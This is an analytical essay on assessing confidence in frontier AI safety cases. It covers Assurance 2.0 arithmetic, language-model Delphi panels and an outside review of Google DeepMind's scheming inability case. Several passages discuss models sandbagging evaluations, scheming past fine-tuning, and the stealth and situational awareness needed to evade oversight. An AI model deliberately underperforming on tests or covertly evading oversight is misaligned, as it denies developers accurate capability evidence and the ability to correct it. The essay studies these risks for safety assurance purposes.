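# Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases

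## What a safety case claims, and what the 2025 paper set out to test

A safety case is an organised argument in which a developer or operator uses evidence to show that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and companies in aviation, rail, defence, healthcare and offshore oil have since adopted it too. More recently, researchers and some AI developers have proposed writing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 9 February 2025, six authors published a paper on how strongly anyone should believe such an argument, a question those proposals had mostly left open.

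The Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988 killed 167 people and destroyed a major North Sea platform. The public inquiry led to regulations requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas, which took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator). In a safety case, an operator might claim that it has a platform's major accident hazards under control. This top-level claim is the conclusion of the whole case, and it is too broad to check directly. The operator therefore splits it into subclaims, one for each hazard, and keeps splitting until it reaches leaf claims, which evidence such as inspection records or test results can support directly.

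The arguments are the steps that connect these levels. A step often depends on a side-claim, a stated condition that must hold for the step to work. For instance, splitting a claim hazard by hazard only works if the list of hazards is complete. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialize in the assurance of critical computer systems, discuss this example in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). They write that an engineer could support the side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

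### How far to believe a yes

A regulator who reads all this must still accept or reject the case. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for offshore inspectors, describes acceptance as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE reads the legal duty to "demonstrate" safety as a duty to show it, not to prove it. In *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says nuclear operators should identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness in their own case.

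Safety cases for AI have the same difficulty. A typical top-level claim is "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two developers could both make that claim, one relying on many independent tests and the other on a single test of doubtful relevance. An executive deciding whether to release the system needs to know which kind of evidence supports the claim. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists quantifying confidence in the arguments as an open problem.

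Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up that problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. By confidence they meant the degree of belief that a claim is true, which they wrote as a probability between 0 and 1 when they quantified it. This can be confusing because a claim about risk already contains a probability. Their analogy is a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past records show that such forecasts fail one time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can say that sun is likely tomorrow and be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast, not the weather.

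The forecasting analogy makes confidence in an AI safety case look better supported than it is. A forecaster finds out every evening whether the forecast was right, but a developer of frontier AI has no comparable record of how past safety cases turned out.

Aviation shows what a confidence figure can do when engineers have good grounds for one. Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, which works out at roughly one failure in a billion hours. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers therefore start from prior confidence that the software has no critical faults, which they base on how they designed and checked it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the arithmetic:

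P(no failure in n flights) = c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ

Here c is the confidence that the software is free of critical faults, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. As the number of flights n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays constant. If c is 0.9, the chance of completing any number of flights without a failure is therefore at least 0.9. But a regulator who approves ten aircraft types at that confidence should expect one of them to have critical faults, so the method also needs experience from flight tests and early service.

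A developer can also trade the two kinds of probability against each other. Barrett and colleagues contrast a very strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", with a weaker one that limits the probability of harm exceeding a given number of dollars or lives. The strong claim sounds better, but the argument for it will probably deserve less confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put the probability inside the claim when the developer wants a strongly argued figure for the system itself, because the argument then has to justify that figure. In some industries, standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics can define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI.

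### The authors and the template they borrowed

Steve Barrett, Philip Fox, Joshua Krook, Tuneer Mondal, Simon Mylius and Alejandro Tlaie wrote the paper for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a British organisation. The paper has close links to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, but is not an AISI publication. The authors thank Marie Buhl for helping to scope and guide the work, and Benjamin Hilton for comments and feedback on its direction. Both have written about safety cases for AISI. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method being tested, also commented on the draft.

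The other link is the safety case that the authors worked on, which they took from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). Four of that paper's seven authors, including Hilton, worked at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Buhl and the other two were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

The template is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Two subclaims support the top-level claim about unacceptable cyber risk. The first is that in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, the system would not "uplift" attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, that is, raise their performance to that of more skilled attackers. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which are attacks unlike any already known.

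Goemans and colleagues use tests to support the subclaim about conventional attacks. They start with a specific scenario, such as a technical non-expert using the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks they derive from it are "capture the flag" exercises, where the solver must break into a target system and recover a hidden string. If the AI cannot raise the non-expert's score to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the subclaim holds, provided that several side-claims are also true. The exercises must resemble real attacks, the score thresholds must match what real attackers can do, and the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. If the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, the last side-claim is false.

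Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the subclaim about novel attacks needs different support. The developer has to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. This half of the "inability" argument therefore relies on the developer noticing trouble and reacting in time, and has little to do with inability.

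Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that their claims are binary, as if a claim supported by evidence were 100% true. They suggested that later researchers attach probabilities to the claims and carry them up through the structure. This mattered to AISI in practice because, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, its own account of the template, it expects confidence in an inability argument to fall as a model's test results approach the danger thresholds. A binary claim would not show that decline until it changed from true to false.

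### The stages of Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues judged the template with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. The method has three stages and aims for a justification that is "indefeasible", meaning that people have challenged and defended it so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

In the first stage the developer builds a positive case that is logically sound. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on this because a step that only makes its conclusion likely has a gap, which could hide a safety flaw. As an example, Barrett and colleagues filled in part of the novel-attack branch with invented details. The claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new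 type of attack and take the AI offline. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the shutdown takes one more. These times add up to seven days, but the total could be longer if there are delays between the activities. The developer therefore adds a side-claim that the activities happen in sequence and without delay, which completes the deduction and shows reviewers exactly which assumption to challenge.

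Evidence cannot guarantee a claim in this way, so assessors have to weigh it. They ask how much the evidence raises belief in the claim, since a supporting test result adds little if everyone already believed the claim. If the evidence is weighty enough, assessors treat the leaf claim as true in the rest of the argument.

The second stage is a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Developers want their own system to pass, and Barrett and colleagues worry that this could bias the developers' reasoning. They propose an adversarial process in which the developer argues for safety as hard as it can and challengers, some from outside the company, try to find flaws in the argument. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported.

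A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. In the seven-day example, the developer has tested its emergency shutdown and adds the side-claim that the test represents real conditions. Evidence that decision-makers ignore the protocol when under pressure to keep a system online would rebut that side-claim.

An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The developer may have records suggesting that its monitoring catches new attacks within a day, but novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks in the past, which casts doubt on those records. One could also read that history as a rebuttal of the one-day claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this, since people often have a doubt before they know exactly which part of the case it weakens.

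An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the evidence is correct. Suppose the model failed the capture-the-flag exercises and the testers made no mistakes. Goemans and colleagues point out that skills can interact, so adding up scores from separate tasks may miss what the model can do in a real attack. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and safety engineers later added undermining defeaters.

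The third stage deals with the doubts that remain. Assessors estimate how likely each one is to matter and how bad the result would be, then decide openly whether to accept the risk. In the cyber example, Barrett and colleagues supposed that a minor doubt remained about how quickly monitoring would catch a novel attack. To accept that doubt, someone has to estimate the harm from an attack whose nature is unknown by definition, which was the reason for relying on monitoring. Assurance 2.0 offers no procedure for making this estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, but they do not develop the idea.

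### What a number was supposed to add

None of these stages has to produce a probability for the top-level claim, but Barrett and colleagues wanted one for practical reasons. A developer could use it to identify which doubts matter most and to decide when it has done enough safety work. It could also help in comparing two ways of arguing for the same claim, and it would give executives something more graduated than yes or no. Barrett and colleagues thought that using a probability to decide when to stop might suit the models of the time, which they placed at the lower end of the risk scale. They reasoned that the most dangerous systems may require maximum effort whatever the probability is.

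They knew that many safety engineers distrust such figures. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom one viewed quantitative methods favourably and 13 viewed them negatively. An earlier review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had found that some proposed techniques give implausible results, and that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them.

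Assurance 2.0 appealed to Barrett and colleagues partly because it had an answer to that criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities conservatively, and only for arguments that have already passed the logical checks. Barrett and colleagues listed whether this is enough as a question for future research. The method was also recent, and its creators had described it in enough detail for outsiders to apply.

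Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advised using the results mainly for comparison, because the absolute figures mean little. Barrett and colleagues accepted this limit, tried using a panel of language models to supply probabilities, and found that even a small fragment of the argument needed very high confidence in every part.

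## Calculating confidence from the parts of an argument

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in the seven-day claim from the novel-attack branch. Its three leaf claims, on detection, revision and shutdown, each rest on evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. Adding the side-claim that the activities follow each other without delay makes seven parts, each of which needs a number. Barrett and colleagues invented the numbers to illustrate the method.

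| Leaf claim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The side-claim about sequence and delay has a confidence of 0.8.

### Two rules for combining the numbers

Because the argument is deductive, the seven-day claim must be true if all seven parts are true. Barrett and colleagues therefore set confidence in a claim C equal to the probability that its side-claim W and its subclaims S₁ to Sₙ all hold:

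P(C) = P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If the two are independent, knowing the first makes no difference to the second, and the plain probabilities can simply be multiplied. This is the product rule:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

For the seven-day claim it gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

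The second rule works with doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The seven parts fail to hold together if at least one of them is false. The probability of that cannot be greater than the sum of the separate doubts, because the sum counts every case with two false parts twice. Hence the sum-of-doubts rule:

doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)

The doubts in the example add up to 1.5, which would make confidence −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so Barrett and colleagues round it up to 0.

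They also wrongly state that the doubt in C equals the sum if the doubts are independent, and they list independence among the rule's assumptions. If two independent claims each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 19%, not 20%, because both are false 1% of the time. The sum is exact only when no two of the claims can be false together, but it is an upper limit on the doubt in C however the claims are related.

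The three activities in the example are not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that they may share a budget, a team and research findings. This weakens the case for 0.17, but the sum-of-doubts limit still holds. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that all seven parts hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the confidence in the weakest part.

The seven-day claim could also be true when one of its parts is false. If monitoring takes two days to detect an attack but staff revise the safety case in three, the AI can still be offline on the sixth day. Barrett and colleagues noticed that a quick revision could leave more time for the shutdown. Neither rule can account for this, because both estimate confidence that every step meets its own deadline, which is a stricter condition than the developer's seven-day claim.

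### Why each part needs 99.3%

A confidence of 0.17 is too low to justify releasing a system, so Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident they would need to be in each part to reach 95% overall. No part can be below 95%, and if one part is exactly 95%, the other six must be certain. They divided the doubt evenly among the seven parts. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, each part can have a seventh of the 5% total, so it needs a confidence of 99.29%. Under the product rule, each part needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is 99.27%. The two rules give nearly the same result because small doubts seldom coincide.

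A full safety case has many more than seven parts. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 50 parts needs about 99.90% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and one with 100 parts needs about 99.95%. If confidence in each part stays at 99.3%, the product rule gives an overall confidence of about 70% for 50 parts and 50% for 100.

Barrett and colleagues thought that even 99.3% confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any claim in the fragment, because so much depends on people and organisations as well as on a poorly understood AI. Confidence of 99.95% would mean being wrong about one such claim in 2,000. Without a record of past safety cases, it is hard to see how anyone could distinguish it from 99.5%, yet confidence in the whole argument would be 95% at the higher level and about 61% at the lower.

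The rules also tend to give more thorough arguments lower scores, because every additional claim lowers the result unless it is certain. If the developer deleted the side-claim about delays, confidence in the seven-day claim would rise from 0.17 to 0.22. The logical check should prevent this, because the argument is no longer deductive without that side-claim. But if two sound arguments support the same claim, the one that states more of its assumptions will still tend to score lower. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand. Barrett and colleagues objected that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

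### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also used the product rule to help a safety team decide the order in which to investigate defeaters. The team has to resolve all of them eventually, but a good order can expose a serious flaw sooner. It starts with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then takes those that would force the widest changes if they proved correct. It ranks the rest by a score:

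score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the team's estimate of how likely the defeater is to be correct. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is a rating, from 0 to 1, of the work involved. The team chooses the three weights.

The worked example compares two defeaters. The first is the history of novel attacks that went unnoticed for weeks, with a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6. Refuting it would raise the evidence figure for detection from 0.6 to 0.85 and confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. The second is evidence that decision-makers ignore the shutdown protocol under pressure, with a probability of 0.65 and an effort of 0.8. Refuting it would raise that confidence from 0.17 to 0.20. With all weights set to 1, the scores are (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and (0.65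 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team investigates the unnoticed attacks first.

The impacts of 0.08 and 0.03 come from subtracting figures that Barrett and colleagues had rounded. Without that rounding, the impacts are closer to 0.07 and 0.02, which changes the scores slightly but not their order.

A bigger problem is that the score adds benefits that cannot both occur. The team gains confidence only if it refutes the defeater, yet the formula counts that gain in full even when the defeater is almost certainly correct. Multiplying the impact by the chance of refutation would fix this. The correction would not change the order in the worked example, but it would in some other cases. For example, a team might give impact ten times the weight of probability and compare two defeaters that need equal effort. The first has a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.3, and the second has a probability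 of 0.5 and an impact of 0.2. With effort set to 1, the published formula scores them 3.9 and 2.5, while the corrected formula scores them 1.2 and 1.5, which reverses their order.

Barrett and colleagues wanted weights partly so that a team short of resources could give effort more importance, but doubling the weight on effort, w₃, halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. They did notice that probability affects the scores far more than impact does when the weights are equal, and they advised teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

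### Graydon and Holloway's objection

All of this assumes that a calculated confidence figure is meaningful, which NASA researchers had disputed years earlier. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) examined twelve techniques. They altered the proposers' own examples, keeping the original weights and rules where they could to avoid accusations of misusing a technique. Nine of the techniques produced implausible results, and they had no suitable worked example for the other three.

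Graydon and Holloway tested a technique that rates how well evidence supports a safety claim, using a claim about 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the rating was 0.801. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with strong evidence to the contrary, the rating fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence for the other hazards masked the problem. They then relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the rating dropped to 0.079. In an example of another technique, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 89% to 86%.

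Graydon and Holloway also argued that those who propose a technique must prove that it works, and that one plausible example proves very little. People may trust a precise-looking number more than an equally uncertain verbal judgement. Graydon and Holloway suggested testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system give similar results, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents.

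In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that most of the implausible results come from calculating confidence in unsound arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors who had almost no confidence that a hazard list was complete would reject the argument before calculating anything.

This answers the extreme cases well, but the method can more easily miss a less extreme one. Suppose a claim rests on 20 equally important subclaims, 19 with a confidence of 99% and one with 50%. Their average is about 97%. Someone still has to decide whether a subclaim at 50% counts as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no fixed cut-off. They admit that most methods, including their own new one, are not very sensitive to a single weak subclaim among many. They suggest also applying the older rules as a warning, and here the product rule would give 41%. They still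 don't meet the demand for testing, because they defend the method with worked calculations rather than trials on assessors.

### The December 2025 revision

Bloomfield and Rushby largely accepted the criticism of the product rule itself. Graydon and Holloway had shown that a similar calculation was very sensitive to the number of subclaims. In their report of 29 December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either the product or the sum of doubts for general use. Both calculations make confidence in the top-level claim very low and take almost no account of how the argument works.

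Their new method calculates how much of the doubt about a claim its subclaims remove. The result depends on why the argument has several subclaims. In one example, the claim is that a piece of software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but could do damage if a fault activated it. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If testing and static analysis fail independently, the claim is in doubt only where both have failed. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. The old product rule gives 85.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either testing or static analysis alone.

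The assessors must then multiply by their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the result falls to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the second method has reduced confidence, though Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. Graydon and Holloway complained of this kind of implausible result. The reduction is implausible because the test results would still be worth something if the two methods turned out not to be independent. Using 95% as the fallback for that case would give about 99% overall.

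Bloomfield and Rushby's recalculation still gives low confidence in the seven-day claim. They treat it as a series of steps that build on each other and must all succeed. Staff can revise the safety case in response to an attack only after someone detects it, and the shutdown follows the revision. The probability of success is therefore the probability of detection, multiplied by the probability of timely revision given detection and the probability of timely shutdown given both. They argue that the original estimates were already conditional (the five days allowed for revision, for instance, start at detection), so the original product is exact here. They get 21.772%, which leaves out the side-claim about delays. Including that claim at 0.8 brings the figure back to 17%.

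The choice of rule can matter more than the estimates that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby applied seven rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Five of the results show the range:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independently | Product | 0.612 |
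| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| They overlap completely | Highest single figure | 0.9 |
| Each covers the whole claim, independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

An assessor who mistakes steps that must all succeed for diverse evidence could therefore calculate a confidence of 0.997 instead of 0.612. The logical check would not reveal this error, because it requires all the subclaims to be true either way.

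Where the dependencies are more complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with probabilities attached. In their example, faulty software had a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the standard for judging the test results was unreliable. Requiring a specification that was easier to test against cut this to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the inputs, and value such exercises mainly for showing where an argument is weak. The work involved can deter practitioners. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) modelled how the effort of three existing methods grows with the size of the argument. Belief networks took more effort on average than an alternative called Certus.

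In a new version of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still treat logic and the search for defeaters as the primary tests and the calculation as an additional tool.

For frontier AI, the most useful part of the revision is its way of calculating confidence from diverse evidence. Barrett and colleagues had already suggested that confidence might improve if separate arguments relied on different mechanisms. A part of the argument that needs 99.3% confidence could reach it with two independent lines of evidence at about 92% each, which sounds far more achievable. But the two lines may not be independent. A model may appear unable to help attackers in two sets of hacking exercises, but if it deliberately underperforms on one, it may well do so on the other. In the worst case, the second set adds nothing and confidence stays at 92%.

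How much that shortfall matters depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = c × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − c) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million if the safety argument is right and one in a hundred if it is wrong. At 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about one in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the one-in-a-million figure tenfold would barely change the overall chance.

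## Trials of the methods: a panel of language models and a review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues invented the confidence figures in their seven-day example, but a developer would need real figures for an actual system. Some follow directly from test results, while others need a judgement about the future, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day. For these judgements, Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They used copies of a language model in place of the experts.

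### Fifty copies of one model

The panel had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A script gave each instance one of 40 expert roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and asked it for the probability of an event. After each round, the instances received the individual answers and their average and spread. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave the most weight to instances whose answers changed least from round to round.

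Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions had appeared after 1 December 2023 and had since resolved. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra news.

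Good calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is different from accuracy. Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to expect. Another forecaster who says 90% for each of the 40 events that happen and 10% for each of the 60 that don't is far more useful but worse calibrated, because all the events given a 90% chance happened. Barrett and colleagues compared the panel with Metaculus on calibration, not accuracy, and the panel's probabilities were less extreme. Their result is therefore compatible with the panel being much worse than the human forecasters at predicting which events will happen.

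Barrett and colleagues also found that the panel tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if disagreement and error were unrelated. They called this a strong tendency, which is too strong a description for a single test on 100 questions.

They then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs.

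| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers have limited sight of enhancements to the model | 62% ± 7 |
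| The model schemes and bypasses fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

If the 73% is right, the chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27%. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to mitigate most of the defeaters with further work, so this figure describes an unfinished template. The estimates would also be of little use in the ranking formula, because seven of the eight lie within 11 percentage points of each other and a single run could easily change their order.

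The small variation between runs does not show that the panel's answers are accurate. Barrett and colleagues saw it as a strength, since human assessors often give very different answers. But all 50 instances learned from the same data, so they are likely to share the same mistakes, and running the panel again cannot reveal them. The weighting may make this worse, because an instance gains influence when it repeats a wrong answer and loses influence when it corrects one.

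The Metaculus test is also a poor guide to the defeater estimates because every Metaculus question had a definite answer by a set date. The claim that evaluators "may bias tasks under pressure", which is one of the defeaters, will never get such an answer.

### Newer models and human experts

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o-mini. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, using three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other agents was off by 12 to 20 points.

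This is good evidence that newer models can make sensible estimates when they have relevant data. It is less reassuring for a developer about to release its most capable model yet, because on one benchmark the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. The cyber argument also needs 99.3% confidence in each part, and a panel with an average error of five points could not distinguish 99% from 94%.

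The panellists estimated their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz also used questions about ransomware to measure how much the expert roles contributed. When the same model played different roles, its first-round answers differed by 2.4 points on average, and discussion reduced this to 0.5. When different models played the same role, their answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after discussion. A panel built on one model can therefore reach a consensus that a panel built on another would not share. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round spread and at disagreement between models, since the final spread understates the uncertainty.

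They distinguish estimating a risk from forecasting an event. A forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome, and they cite studies from 2024 in which language models approached the accuracy of human crowds. An estimate of the chance that a given kind of attacker would succeed against a given kind of target can't be checked against any single outcome, so researchers often compare the model's estimate with those of human experts.

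*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from nine cybersecurity experts with those from five simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steve Barrett and Alejandro Tlaie, who also worked on the GPT-4o-mini panel, co-wrote the paper. Both groups estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers who target small and medium-sized companies. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15%. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, and in some cases the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large under the human estimates as under the simulated ones.

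The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that the more capable AI would help attackers less, which contradicted the premise in their prompt that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact figures.

The human answers are an uncertain standard, because experts can disagree so much that a model can match some of them without being right. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two human panels estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with an AI's help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel.

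Simulated panels may be most useful for exposing badly worded questions. In the ransomware exercise, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that most panellists had multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only those who pay. After the question was reworded, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to repeat a question takes far longer. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw simulated experts as a possible supplement to human ones, or even a replacement, partly because few people know both AI and the relevant field well.

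### What practitioners said about numbers

Estimates that take less work to produce would answer only some of the objections that safety engineers raised in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. Of the 13 critics of quantitative methods, 11 knew of such methods but had never used one on a real system. Only two of the 19 practitioners interviewed had done so, including the one who was in favour. The interviewers recruited through their own professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

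Some practitioners thought a number with no basis in reality was worse than no number, because managers who trust figures elsewhere in engineering would trust this one too. One imagined telling a regulator that he was 86% confident a system would not hurt anyone, and having to explain where that figure came from. Others doubted that people could turn their understanding of a process into a probability at all. Ten of the 19 said the results were hard to interpret. For example, it was hard to know whether 0.82 is high enough to release a system.

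Thirteen mentioned the extra work. One published method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of an argument and three for each claim above those, so a case with 500 claims needs at least 1,500 numbers. A panel of language models could produce these quickly, but that would not help the engineer who has to defend the 86%.

All 19 practitioners relied on some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One said that searching for defeaters had exposed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed, and that around half of them were hard to fix.

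### DeepMind's argument and its outside reviewers

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried review and defeaters on a frontier AI safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published in May 2025. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with the developer, unlike the evaluation organisation METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company.

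Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer intended. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way. To do so, a misaligned AI would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. If it needs both, showing that it lacks either is enough. DeepMind offered five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough on them for DeepMind to conclude that it lacked the necessary abilities.

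The reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit, but they could not work out exactly what it covered because it never defined "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left society to set the threshold. To proceed, the reviewers had to define the term themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

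The reviewers also found the setting unclear. DeepMind said that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that edits code for Android can do much more damage than one confined to a research team. It was also unclear whether the case covered the model alone or together with its tools, memory and permissions. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

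### Accidents and deliberate sabotage

DeepMind supported the premise about stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do so. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found no threat modelling or examples, only a short paragraph asserting the point.

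The reviewers offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. The reviewers argued that both depended on access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls.

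Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike loss meets that threshold, so the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm" is false if taken literally.

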